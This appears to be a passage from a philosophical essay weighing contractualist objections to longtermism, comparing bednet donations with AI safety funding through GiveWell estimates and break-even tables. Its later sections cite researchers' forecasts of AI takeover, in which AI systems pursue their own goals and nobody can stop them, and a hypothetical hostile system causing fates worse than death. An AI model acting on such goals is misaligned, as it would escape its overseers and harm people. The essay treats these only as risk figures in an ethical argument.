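To avoid this conclusion, critics must say that it matters who has the great lives, that an outcome can be better for someone and worse for nobody without being better overall, or that "better than" is not transitive. A second argument replaces the assumption that identities don't matter with the weaker assumption that we can always compare outcomes with the same number of people. A third shows that critics must sometimes deny that one outcome is better than another even though it has more total well-being, a higher average and less inequality.

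Wilkinson brings in risk with another chain of small steps, starting from a great future that is certain. At each step, the probability of success falls very slightly and the possible future becomes vastly better. If every step is an improvement, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fantastic future is eventually better than the certain great one. Critics who accept the conclusion about the riskless case but reject this one must again either reject transitivity or say that at some step no gain, however large, makes up for a tiny loss of probability. Wilkinson calls the second view "Timidity" and considers it absurd.

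The same conclusion follows from what is good for each person. Suppose that a fantastic life is worth 2,000 on the same scale. We can give a group of future people great lives for certain, or gamble on giving those same people fantastic lives:

- with the certain option, each person can expect 1
- with the gamble, each can expect 0.001 × 2,000 + 0.999 × 0 = 2

If people's prospects depend on their expected well-being, the gamble improves everyone's prospects, so many ex ante theorists would find it hard to object to it.

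A final argument from Wilkinson doesn't rely on the riskless case. It would be odd if a choice we make today depended on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which we can't affect. Wilkinson proves that anyone who takes this thought seriously, and accepts three other modest principles, must agree that a small chance of a better future can be better than a certain benefit to the present. The results extend to preventing extinction if we also assume that an outcome doesn't get worse when existing people's lives improve and an extremely happy person is added.

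Wilkinson finds the drawbacks of rejecting longtermism in this way "collectively too great to bear" and advises critics to dispute the facts instead. Partial aggregationists might find this less persuasive, because many of them already reject transitivity. Rejecting it would let them avoid several of the results, though not the one about ancient Egypt.

Curran can accept all of Wilkinson's results, having granted that the long-term option may be better. But it may not be possible to separate what is better from what we ought to do so sharply. In a discussion of stakes-sensitivity, Chappell questioned how we could be obliged to do something that we ought to hope we fail to do. If the best outcome is that the train runs over the man, the bystander should presumably try to pull the lever while hoping that it jams. Full aggregationists would also have to hope that the train runs over the man,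 but they would not try to save him. Curran could reply that we shouldn't always hope for the better outcome. If Curran instead denies that the man's death would be better, Wilkinson's results become relevant again.

### The debate among effective altruists

Greaves and MacAskill had therefore considered non-aggregation before Curran developed it into a full argument against longtermism in October 2022. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre that published *The Case for Strong Longtermism* and Wilkinson's results, also published Curran's working paper, so longtermism's academic defenders were among the first to circulate the argument against it.

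The argument reached a wider audience in 2023, when Rethink Priorities posted *If contractualism, then AMF* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post was part of a series on alternatives to maximising expected value, which also examined whether maximising it favours work on existential risk. Replying to comments, Bob Fischer described the post as a complement to Curran's work. Curran had already defended the conclusion for ex post views, and the post defended it for ex ante views.

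Many commenters accepted that contractualism has this kind of implication and took that as a reason to reject the theory. One, who was writing a paper on limited aggregation, raised the problem of statistical lives with a case much like Francis's choice between Ted and the eight hundred New Yorkers. This commenter thought the problem was as close to a decisive argument as moral philosophy gets. Others doubted that contractualism would favour bednets over an enormously expensive cure for one dying patient, or that it covers enough of morality to determine what a donor should do.

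Another objection was that contractualists could never look for better charities. Suppose a donor is certain to help one person, A, but could investigate whether to help B or C instead, and has no idea what the investigation will show. Investigating would give each of them a one-in-three chance of receiving help. A would lose about 67 percentage points and B and C would gain only 33 each, so the donor should not investigate. But if the donor first considers only B, A loses 50 points and B gains 50, which is permissible. Adding C then lowers A's and B's chances by about 17 points each and raises C's by 33, so the donor is required to do it. The result strangely depends on the order in which the donor considers people.

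Fischer accepted that ex ante contractualism faces the problem of statistical lives, calling the problem bad but "not a dealbreaker". Fischer thinks every moral theory has some terrible implications because our considered judgments conflict, and that people who insist on perfect consistency tend to accept conclusions that ought to horrify them. Fischer prefers to consult several theories and look for actions that most of them support.

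Another comment used Derek Parfit's example of someone who leaves broken glass in the woods, where a child steps on it many years later. Each person is very unlikely to be the one hurt, so contractualism might seem to give us no reason to bury the glass. Fischer replied that contractualists can still call it callous to leave the glass, and that in practice burying it hardly ever means abandoning somebody with a more serious need. The second point is true of broken glass, but a donor who reduces existential risk usually does leave somebody else without help.

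Fischer's general reply was that the post defended only the conditional in its title. It was not meant to show that contractualism is true, or that all resources should go to the Against Malaria Foundation. The intended practical lesson was that anyone who gives some credence to such views should probably not put everything into reducing existential risk.

That lesson needs another premise about how to act when we are unsure which moral theory is right. Suppose a donor is 90 percent confident in full aggregation and 10 percent confident in contractualism. If the donor divides the money in proportion, a tenth goes to bednets. But if the donor also weighs how much is at stake on each theory, the longtermist figure of a hundred lives for every $100 may be high enough that all the money goes to longtermist work. The conditional could then be true without changing what this donor does.

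Commenters also thought the post claimed more than its argument supported. One objected to its summary of contractualism because contractualism is a broad family of theories, some equivalent to utilitarianism, and Fischer agreed that the family is broad. Another called the title misleading because the post denied having shown that many of the movement's global poverty projects are better than the alternatives. Fischer accepted that a more accurate title would make the much narrower claim that if Scanlon's contractualism is true, and Curran is right about its ex post version, we should probably fulfil any duties to help distant strangers through "high impact, high confidence interventions like AMF". The narrower title drops the claims that everything a donor gives must go to such charities and that AMF is the best one.

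In 2025 Curran's main paper appeared in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, and Oxford University Press published *Essays on Longtermism*. The book contains *The Case for Strong Longtermism* and a chapter in which Curran argues that contractualism and longtermism are largely incompatible. Curran admits there that many readers will see the argument as a reductio of contractualism, as many of Fischer's commenters had. The Effective Altruism Forum held an essay competition on the book that September. Contributors introduced their chapters in a *Summary thread* (2025) to help entrants choose what to respond to. At least one entrant wrote about Curran's chapter.

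No published evidence shows that any funder, donor tool or adviser has changed how it allocates money because of the argument. A change among individual donors might be hard to notice, because anyone the argument persuaded would probably give to charities that GiveWell already recommended for other reasons.

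## Whether bednet donations are also small risk reductions spread over many people

Arthur's ten patients will die without his money, whereas most children who sleep under a net from the Against Malaria Foundation would have survived without it, and some will die of malaria despite it. Paying for nets therefore also reduces many people's risks by a small amount, which is what critics of aggregation object to in work on extinction. Whether their objection still favours nets depends on how small the reductions are, and on which people we think of the donor as helping.

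### What a net does for one child

A commenter on Rethink Priorities' post guessed that a net might lower someone's chance of dying by about 0.3 percentage points. An earlier forum post, *Concerns about AMF from GiveWell reading*, gives a close figure based on GiveWell's model at the time: protecting a thousand young children for a year would save 2.72 lives.

Recent estimates are higher, at least where malaria is worst. In a report on a grant for Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, GiveWell (2026) estimates that malaria would kill 1.1 percent of children under five each year without nets, that nets halve this risk, and that the protection lasts for a year and a half. The risk of death for a child who would otherwise have slept without a net therefore falls by:

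0.011 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.00825

GiveWell expects the grant to protect about 300,000 additional children with nets and prevent about 2,500 of their deaths, at a cost of $3,700 per life saved. That is one death averted for every 120 of these children, or an average reduction of about 0.8 percentage points in each child's risk of death.

Children elsewhere gain less. The table shows the same calculation for Uganda, using GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), and for Nigeria, using GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, a report on a grant from December 2024.

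| Place | Yearly risk of dying of malaria | Cut in that risk | Years of protection | Fall in one child's risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ituri | 1.1% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.83 percentage points |
| Uganda | 0.64% | 51% | 2 | 0.65 percentage points |
| Nigeria | 0.68% | 55% | 1.2 | 0.45 percentage points |

The least certain number is the share of children malaria kills each year. GiveWell's middle range for Ituri is 0.44 to 1.8 percent, which would put a child's gain between about 0.3 and 1.4 percentage points.

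Randomised trials suggest a similar figure. Cochrane's review of them, *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria*, finds that nets reduce child deaths from all causes by 17 percent, saving 5.6 lives a year for every thousand children protected. Over a year and a half, that lowers a child's risk of death by 0.84 percentage points. This figure and the one for Ituri are not fully independent, because GiveWell bases its estimate of how well nets work on the same review. The trials also took place between 1987 and 2001, before many mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticide.

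GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"* presents some newer evidence from rural parts of the Congo with a lot of malaria. It compares children born in the year after a net campaign with children born just before it. Mortality was 1.3 percentage points lower among those born afterwards, but the margin of error includes no effect.

Nets are cheap enough for these small gains to save many lives. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes a grant of $276 million for nets throughout the Congo. GiveWell expects it to put 46 million additional nets into people's homes, at about $6 each, and to avert 67,000 deaths, or about $4,100 per death averted. About two people sleep under each net. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives an average of $5,500 per life saved for the Against Malaria Foundation's work in 2022–2024.

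The more promising of Rethink Priorities' two examples of work on extinction offered each living person a one-in-300,000 chance of being saved. A child in Ituri gains about 2,500 times as much from a bednet, and one of Arthur's patients gains about 120 times as much as the child. Critics of aggregation usually discuss only benefits as small as the first or as large as the last, and the benefit from a bednet falls between them.

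### Which children does a donor help?

The comparison with extinction assumes that we know which children will receive the nets. Suppose instead that a $5,000 gift will avert about one death, but that the nets could go to any of 50 million people. If each of them is equally likely to be the person saved, each gains:

1 / 50,000,000 = 0.00000002

That is a chance of 2 in 100 million. Arthur's research would give each inhabitant of the threatened country a chance of 50 in 100 million, so on this description the research gives each person 25 times the chance that the nets do. The donor still spends the same money and saves the same number of lives. The only difference is that we assigned the claims before finding out where the nets will go.

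This is a fairly realistic description of what donors know. People who give to GiveWell's Top Charities Fund may wait up to six months to learn which programme their money will support. Even a gift for a particular province may in effect pay for nets elsewhere, because other funders shift their money in response. Before the $276 million grant, the Against Malaria Foundation estimated that 74 million people in 16 provinces would otherwise go without nets. Coefficient Giving (2026), which provided most of the grant, puts the number of unfunded provinces at 10.

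Rethink Priorities concedes that most philanthropists are not handing nets to people who will otherwise certainly die, and that giving is more like "randomly selecting n people in some region of the world". It replies that everyone in the pool still gains something, and that although any particular child is unlikely to die of malaria, "the probability of making a difference is quite high".

The second point is true of larger gifts. If a gift averts one death in expectation and the children's risks are independent, it has about a 63 percent chance of saving at least one child. A gift five times as large has a chance of over 99 percent, whereas Arthur's research has a one-in-two-million chance of saving anyone.

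But it is hard to see how an ex ante theorist can use this, since each person's prospects are the same whether the risks are separate or shared. If the likelihood of saving someone counts in favour of nets, something other than individual prospects matters. The ex ante theorist then has to explain why it doesn't also matter when the choice is between saving one identified person and saving hundreds of statistical lives.

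The reply would suit an ex post theorist much better. Malaria deaths are largely separate events, so a big enough campaign is almost certain to save people who would have died, and their claims need hardly any discount. Moreno's non-aggregationist, who wants a good chance of satisfying at least one strong claim, could also use the reply. Rethink Priorities' best reason for preferring nets is an ex post one, even though it defends them on the ex ante view.

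An ex ante theorist might insist on the narrower description, since the wide one has odd results. If we measure claims by what the donor knows, people have strong claims when the donor names their village, but almost none when the donor lets GiveWell find the neediest province. Leaving the choice to someone better informed shouldn't give a donor less reason to give.

Steuwer's suggestion of using objective risk would help if the nets' destination were already settled and the donor didn't know it, but often it isn't settled. For example, GiveWell can't say exactly which provinces its largest grant adds, because planning is still under way.

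We might do better to judge the campaign as a whole. The $276 million grant should bring nets to nearly every household in the country, so chance does not decide who gets one, and a child's claim depends on what the net does for that child. A small donor could then say their gift is part of a campaign that substantially benefits these children. This seems a natural way to think about nets, but donors to AI safety can ask us to judge their gifts the same way.

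### Mary and the billion-dollar cure

Even if we fix the recipients, contractualism may put some cause other than preventing extinction ahead of nets. The commenter who guessed 0.3 percentage points imagined a woman named Mary who will almost certainly die painfully of a rare disease unless someone spends a billion dollars on a cure. That is about three dollars per American. Losing three dollars is trivial compared with dying, so contractualism seems to require every American to pay.

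Three dollars is also fairly close to the price of a net. On the commenter's figures, the choice is between curing Mary and buying more than 300 million nets. At the current price of $6, the same money would buy about 167 million nets and, at the cost per death averted in the Congo, save about 240,000 people. But Mary's claim is still about 120 times as strong as any child's in Ituri, so under pairwise comparison we should cure Mary.

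The commenter regards this as a reductio of contractualism when applied to scarce resources, because it turns a well-known bias towards identifiable victims into a moral principle. Also, if contractualists should spend the money on Mary, the claim in the title of Rethink Priorities' post, "if contractualism, then AMF", is false. Bob Fischer found this second problem more worrying than the charge that contractualism is false.

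Fischer endorsed another commenter's reply that the children's claims are relevant to Mary's. Death is as bad for a child as for Mary, so we may add up many small chances of avoiding it, whereas no number of ice creams could outweigh her life. Once the children's chances are added up, the case for the nets is much stronger than the case for saving Mary.

This is awkward for Rethink Priorities' verdict that Amy's claim outweighs two hundred others because it is fifty times as strong as any of them. Mary's claim is 120 times as strong as a child's, so the same reasoning suggests that hers outweighs the children's. Someone who wants to favor the nets should therefore give up the verdict about Amy.

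Contractualists also can't say that every chance of death is relevant, however small, as the other commenter suggested they might. Everyone's tiny chance of dying in a catastrophe would then count too, as it does on Francis's rule, and contractualists would have no objection left to reducing existential risk. They have to set the smallest relevant chance of death somewhere between one in 120 and one in 300,000.

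Voorhoeve's test gives some support to such a line, since a person is permitted to refuse a one-in-120 risk of death for a stranger's sake but not a far smaller risk. This is the most promising argument for putting nets ahead of both Mary and work on extinction. But it requires partial aggregation, and it works only if we hold fixed who receives the nets. If we spread a child's gain over 50 million people, each person's share falls far below any line that would exclude the work on extinction.

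Fischer next suggests that people have weaker claims to large amounts of our resources than to small amounts. Mary's claim to a billion dollars might then be weaker than a child's claim to the price of a net. This makes sense when paying is a burden, but three dollars is hardly a burden on anyone, and a philanthropist who has already decided to give away a billion dollars loses the same amount whether it pays for Mary's cure or for nets. The cost of the cure then matters mainly because the money could help other people, and contractualists are supposed to consider those people one at a time.

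The problem with dividing each person's claim by their share of the cost is that it brings back full aggregation. Arthur's two options cost the same, and an inhabitant's share of the cost of the research is one ten-millionth of a patient's share of the cost of the treatment. The inhabitant's claim is about one two-millionth as strong as the patient's, so it is five times as strong per dollar. On this measure, Arthur should fund the research by a margin of five to one, the same margin we get from comparing fifty expected lives with ten.

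Fischer would also limit the comparison to options that philanthropists take seriously. Nobody is asking them for a billion dollars to cure Mary, so contractualism might still favour nets among the choices they have. This is reasonable advice for a donor who has narrowed the choice to nets or AI safety, but it is a weaker defence of the general conclusion because effective altruists chose their options by looking for high expected value. Fischer admitted that it would be "a bit surprising" if this had also produced the best list for a contractualist.

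### Aid with surer effects

GiveWell's four top charities all work by prevention. They provide bednets, malaria medicine, vitamin A supplements and cash incentives for vaccination, and each gives many children a slightly better chance of survival. Someone who cares about how much each recipient gains should look at other kinds of aid too.

Rethink Priorities mentions cash transfers as a more direct way to help. A poor household that receives money is almost certain to benefit, though the money will usually not save a life. GiveWell's 2023 report values the prevention of a young child's death at 116 times the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. On that scale, the reduction in a child's risk of death in Ituri is worth:

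0.00825 × 116 = 0.96

So the child can expect to gain about as much as someone whose consumption doubles for a year. The comparison is rough because GiveWell designed these weights for adding up benefits, and a net also prevents illness and may raise the child's income later in life. But it suggests that the recipient of a large enough cash transfer would have at least as strong a claim as the child. GiveWell estimated that its 2024 grant for nets was about 14 times as cost-effective as cash transfers. If the two recipients gain similar amounts, most of that advantage comes from the low cost of reaching each additional child, which doesn't count in a pairwise comparison.

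People who are already ill may have much stronger claims than children who would receive bednets. Suppose $5,000 would pay for an operation that lowers a patient's risk of death from 20 to 10 percent. In Ituri, the same money would put about 160 additional children under nets and save slightly more than one life in expectation, compared with a tenth of a life for the operation. But the patient gains about twelve times as much as any of the children, so an ex ante theorist who compares claims in pairs will pay for the operation.

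Malnutrition treatment is a less artificial example, and one that donors take seriously. In a blog post, GiveWell (2026) lists it after malaria and vaccination among the main areas of its 2025 grants. If treatment lowers a malnourished child's risk of death by more than 0.8 percentage points, that child has a stronger claim to treatment than a child in Ituri has to a net.

A net charity could also concentrate on the children in most danger. One commenter noted that some places have about 300 malaria cases a year per thousand people. If half of the people with weak immune systems who caught malaria died of it, a net that prevented every infection would lower such a person's risk of dying by 15 percentage points a year. The 50 percent figure was only an illustration, and real nets may not prevent every infection, but someone at such high risk would have a far stronger claim than the average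 recipient.

The ex ante objection therefore supports treatment for patients in serious danger more clearly than it supports nets. But donors often pay for treatment before anyone knows who the patients will be. A gift to a malnutrition programme may feed a child who is healthy today, and if we assign claims at the time of the gift, we must spread that child's gain over everyone who might fall ill. Arthur avoids this problem because his patients have already been diagnosed. Another commenter suggested that ex ante theorists should perhaps help needy people they know, or people in small communities, even if the money would do them only a hundredth as much good as it would do the global poor. Fischer agreed that contractualists might have a case for different priorities, and said that they would need to do the calculations.

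## How large a cut in AI risk would reverse the verdict

A bed net lowers a child's risk of death by less than one percentage point. Ex ante theorists who put nets ahead of AI safety are therefore assuming that AI safety work lowers any one person's risk of death by less than this. That assumption seemed fairly safe in 2023, when Rethink Priorities made the case for nets, but it looks less safe now that some leading AI researchers think a catastrophe could come within a few years.

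On the ex ante view, the strength of a living person's claim to protection from AI is the product of three numbers:

claim = chance of dying in the catastrophe × share of that chance the work removes × cost of death to that person

Suppose a woman has a 10 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, and a research programme would remove a fiftieth of this risk. If we count the loss of her life as 1, her claim is:

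0.1 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.002

The programme has a one-in-500 chance of saving her, which is about a quarter of what a net does for a child in Ituri.

Rethink Priorities treats death as about equally bad for everyone. If we instead measure the loss in years of life, a 70-year-old has a weaker claim than a two-year-old. This hardly affects pairwise comparisons, because extinction would kill two-year-olds too, and theirs would then be the strongest claims for the research.

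### What Rethink Priorities concedes

Rethink Priorities considers the objection that AI may be far more dangerous than asteroids and we may be able to do far more about it. It replies that "we should just concede" the point, and that contractualists should prefer AI safety to global poverty work if extinction is likely enough and a donor can make a large enough difference.

The post then gives reasons to doubt that these conditions hold. The catastrophe has to threaten people who are alive now, because any particular future person is so unlikely to exist that their claim has almost no weight. Experts disagree enormously about the chance of extinction from AI in the next few decades, and many of their estimates were low when the post appeared. Even if the risk is high, efforts to reduce it might lower it by only "one basis point", or one ten-thousandth.

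This last assumption could mean that the work removes one ten-thousandth of the existing risk, or that it lowers the risk by one in 10,000, which is 0.01 percentage points. The table shows each person's chance of being saved on both readings.

| Risk of extinction | Work removes one ten-thousandth of the risk | Work lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million (asteroid) | 1 in 10 billion | impossible |
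| One in 30 | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Rethink Priorities must mean a proportional cut for asteroids, since nobody can lower a one-in-a-million risk by one in 10,000. But in finance a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a funder who hopes to reduce AI risk by a basis point may well mean an absolute cut of one in 10,000, which is larger.

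If we compare claims in pairs, the claim to a net is stronger whether the cut in AI risk is proportional or absolute. At a 10 percent risk, a child in Ituri gains about 800 times as much from a net as anyone gains from a proportional cut, and about 80 times as much as anyone gains from an absolute one.

For a partial aggregationist, the difference may be decisive. To put nets ahead of Mary's billion-dollar cure, we had to count the claims of children who each stood to gain about 120 times less than she did. If a claim's relevance depends on its strength relative to competing claims, then a claim only 80 times weaker than a child's should count too. About eight billion people have such a claim, and their claims add up to 800,000 expected lives. Claims 800 times weaker than a child's may not count at all, which would make the total zero.

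### The break-even point

To match a net, the work must remove a share of the risk equal to the child's gain from the net divided by the chance of dying in the catastrophe. The table shows this share for a forum commenter's guess that the gain is 0.3 percentage points, and for the gains based on GiveWell's estimates for Nigeria and Ituri.

| Chance of dying in an AI catastrophe | Share to remove if a net gives 0.3 points | If it gives 0.45 points (Nigeria) | If it gives 0.83 points (Ituri) |
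|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 45% | 83% |
| 3% | 10% | 15% | 28% |
| 10% | 3% | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| 30% | 1% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.7% |

The children who would sleep under the nets would also die if humanity went extinct, so beyond the break-even point, the research does more for such a child than the net does. A donor could then justify the choice to the child's parents without adding up claims, in the way that Frick's doctor justifies the risky drug to Ann's parents, as the best choice for that child given what anyone knew.

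The table is slightly too favourable to nets, because a child who survives malaria might still die in the catastrophe. If the risk is 50 percent and the catastrophe would come soon, the net is worth about half as much to the child. The break-even share for Ituri then falls from 1.7 percent to about 0.8 percent.

Nothing similar can happen with Arthur's patients as long as we compare claims in pairs. Suppose everyone in the threatened country had a 50 percent chance of dying and the research would eliminate that risk. Each inhabitant's claim would be worth half a life, which is still less than each patient's claim to nearly a whole one. A strict non-aggregationist would have to treat a single patient even if that left a hundred million people with a 50 percent chance of dying. I doubt that many critics of aggregation would accept this, and partial aggregationists don't have to, since a claim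 worth half a life is surely relevant to one worth a whole life.

### How likely an AI catastrophe is

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training AI models on human feedback, has given some of the highest recent estimates. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in lectures in Toronto in November 2026, soon after he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will slow it down, but thinks the risk would be "exceptionally high" even then. When Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked him about the coming year, he said the risk was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that Christiano was speaking as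 a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board.

We can't put these numbers straight into the formula, because people may survive a takeover. Christiano means a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody can stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards, and that the survivors would no longer govern themselves. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a takeover has a 50 percent chance of happening and would kill half of humanity, and that losing control of their future would be a quarter as bad for the survivors as death. Each person can then expect to lose:

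0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.31 of a life

Work that removed about 2.6 percent of this danger would match a net in Ituri.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the BBC report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). He considers the risk from current models low, and Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026) describes the figure as a forecast for a future without proper safeguards. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called a 10 percent risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety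 organisation, gives a 35 to 40 percent chance of some form of AI takeover by 2040, according to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026).

Other researchers expect less danger in the near term. In the conversation published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. They also disagreed about how well such systems would treat us. If Erdil's 20 percent is right, and such systems would have a one-in-20 chance of killing everyone, the risk from an early explosion is 1 percent. The one-in-20 figure is my assumption, not Erdil's, but under it someone can take fast progress seriously and still end up in the top row of the break-even table.

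Surveys of larger groups are harder to use. A 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament produced an estimate of about 3 percent for the chance of extinction from AI this century, which IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* still cites. The tournament took place before most of the progress that alarms Christiano. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a newer panel, in which AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public answer questions about a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population. If such an event killed only slightly more than a tenth of us, each person's risk of dying in it would be about a tenth of the event's probability.

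### How much of the risk can anyone remove?

Forecasters often estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but they seldom estimate how much a particular effort would reduce that likelihood. Without the second estimate, we can't tell whether any effort falls above or below the break-even point.

Christiano's remarks give a rough idea of what governments could achieve. Suppose that slowing development would lower the chance of a takeover from 50 percent to a still exceptionally high 30 percent. If a takeover would kill half of humanity, each person's risk of death would fall by 10 percentage points, about twelve times as much as a net lowers the risk for a child in Ituri. If slowing development lowered the chance of a takeover by only one percentage point, each person's risk would fall by half a point, which is less than the net does for the child, so the child's claim would be stronger.

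Few donors can slow the whole industry, though. They can at most make a slowdown more likely. If a campaign raised the chance of one by a single percentage point, and the slowdown would cut each person's risk by 10 points, each person would gain:

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

This is 0.1 percentage points, or about an eighth of what the child gains from a net.

Christiano also wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft. According to Constantin, Christiano thinks that fixing security would take months, possibly a year, and that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it. But he admits that few people share his position. A campaign's effect therefore depends on how many people inside the companies it can persuade.

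Technical research is no easier to assess. According to Patel, Christiano doubts that any of today's methods has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under our control. An approach with a 40 percent chance of success could still be enormously valuable. But to measure a claim, we need to know how much further funding would improve those odds, which we can't infer from an estimate of the approach's overall prospects.

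Greaves and MacAskill suggested that spending $1 billion would lower existential risk by at least one in 100,000. On that figure, each person gains about 1/800 as much as a child in Ituri gains from a net. They offered it as a minimum in 2021, so it is weak evidence about what the same money would do now.

It would also be a mistake to combine the highest estimate of the risk with the most hopeful estimate of how much we can reduce it. People often think a catastrophe is likely because they think it is hard to prevent. Somebody who is 99 percent sure that AI will kill us probably expects most safety work to fail, while somebody who puts the risk at 1 percent may think companies will solve the remaining problems without donors' help. People may have the strongest claims to AI safety work if the danger is serious but we still have a good chance of avoiding it.

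### Curran's reply about the starting risk

Many risks that worry longtermists are much larger than the one-in-a-million risk in Arthur's case. Curran replies that a tiny reduction in a risk gives people only weak claims, however large the risk is.

This is right as arithmetic, but many frameworks for governing risk work differently. According to IDM, they treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and would normally require action. On Curran's view, however, the size of the danger doesn't by itself give anyone a strong claim to our help if we can do little about it.

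But Arthur's research halves the risk. If it also halved a 10 percent risk, each inhabitant would gain five percentage points, 100,000 times as much as in the original case. Curran assumes that the absolute cut stays the same as the starting risk rises. That may be true of some work, but a method that prevented one in every hundred dangerous failures would remove more risk if there were more to remove. A small starting risk also limits what anyone could gain, so even a perfect solution could give each of Arthur's inhabitants only a one-in-a-million chance of being saved. Curran acknowledges that a low starting risk limits the possible reduction, but denies that this is the main reason long-term efforts achieve so little for each person.

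Curran's main reason is that we can't predictably control the far future. This is plausible for people who will live a thousand or a hundred thousand years from now, but much less plausible for an AI takeover within three years. The companies that might cause it already exist, and governments can regulate them now. Curran makes an exception for leaving money in trust, which suggests that the objection depends on how reliably we can affect an outcome, and that distance in time is only one of the things that make us unreliable.

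A nearer catastrophe isn't necessarily easier to prevent. Competitors may ignore a company's precautions, or thieves may steal its models. Research also has less time to help. If Kokotajlo is right about the next few years, a project that needs a decade to produce results will hardly reduce the danger. Curran could therefore be right that most AI safety work benefits each person very little, but would need to show this with evidence about AI companies, governments and research, because the general difficulty of shaping the distant future isn't enough to establish it.

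Curran's concession that people who face a large risk may deserve some priority doesn't do much for AI safety when the alternative is a bednet, because the child has the same AI risk as everyone else and the risk of malaria as well. Suppose everyone has a 10 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. A child in Ituri without a net also has about a 1.65 percent chance of dying of malaria over a year and a half, so the child's chance of surviving both is:

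0.9 × 0.9835 = 0.885

Most people in rich countries have a chance close to 0.9. If whoever has the worst prospects gets priority, the child does. For the same reason, Arthur's dying patients would come before the inhabitants of the threatened country. Giving priority to those with the worst prospects might help the case for AI safety more when the alternative is a charity that benefits people who are already comfortable.

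### Fates worse than death

If a fate is bad enough, people could have strong claims even when work on AI gives them only a tiny chance of avoiding it. In the torture example from Rethink Priorities, halving one person's 0.0002 risk of fifty years' torture takes priority over halving another's 0.2 risk of death.

The reduction in the risk of death is a thousand times as large as the reduction in the risk of torture. If claims depend only on expected well-being, the torture must therefore be more than a thousand times as bad as death. If death would cost each person 60 good years, each year of torture would have to be bad enough to cancel out about 1,200 good years. Perhaps some torture is that bad, but the example needs this assumption.

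Rethink Priorities says the verdict also follows from ex ante views that give extra weight to people with poor prospects. But this extra weight alone isn't enough to support the verdict. Unless the torture is more than a thousand times as bad as death, the person with a 0.2 chance of dying has the worse prospects and should get the extra weight. The view that suffering matters more than the loss of an equal amount of happiness would support the verdict better.

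For AI, we also have to multiply by the chance that a takeover leads to torture at all. Rethink Priorities points out that the system would need a very specific kind of misalignment, a great deal of power and the ability to cause suffering far worse than death. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 10 percent, that one takeover in a thousand would lead to such a fate for everyone, and that safety work would remove a hundredth of the danger:

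0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000001

A fate with a one-in-a-million chance of being averted must be about 8,000 times as bad as death to give someone as strong a claim as a child in Ituri has to a bed net. If the chance of a takeover were only 0.1 percent, that fate would have to be about 800,000 times as bad as death. Recent estimates of AI risk therefore make this argument much stronger than it was, though it still depends on a guess about what a hostile system would do.

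Some risks involve enormous total suffering but give no individual a strong claim to have them prevented. Rethink Priorities imagines a future containing vast numbers of insects, each with a life only slightly worse than no life at all. Someone who adds up suffering may think it extremely important to prevent this. A contractualist who thought insects mattered morally would find that none of them had much at stake.

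Rethink Priorities argues for ignoring very small probabilities of torture partly because it would sound strained to tell a child with malaria that we had chosen to make the torture of some future people slightly less likely. If an AI takeover could happen within years, though, the child is one of the people at risk, and we could say that we were protecting the child from something much worse than malaria. But if parents could have either a bed net for their child or a one-in-a-million reduction in the child's risk of torture, I think nearly all of them would take the net, and few of us would call them unreasonable. They are choosing for one person, so their choice can't come from doubts about adding up different people's claims. It suggests that we discount very unlikely horrors even in our own lives, and contractualists can reasonably do the same when they ask what people could accept.

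## Whether the objection would also condemn public health and safety policy

Governments routinely pay for tiny reductions in each person's risk. Seatbelt laws, vaccination campaigns, building codes and flood defences mostly protect people who would have been fine without them. If small improvements in many people's chances can't outweigh one person's urgent need, it is hard to see how a government could justify paying for these measures while some patients still lack treatment.

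The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained why so much of public health works this way. Kelleher's *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks* (2013) describes his point that a risk factor often follows a bell curve, with most people near the middle and only a few at the dangerous end. Each person in the middle has a low risk, but there are so many of them that more deaths often occur there than at the dangerous end. A measure that shifts the whole curve slightly can therefore save more lives than one aimed at the people in most danger. John's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* gives the examples of minimum prices for alcohol and the routine prescription of statins.

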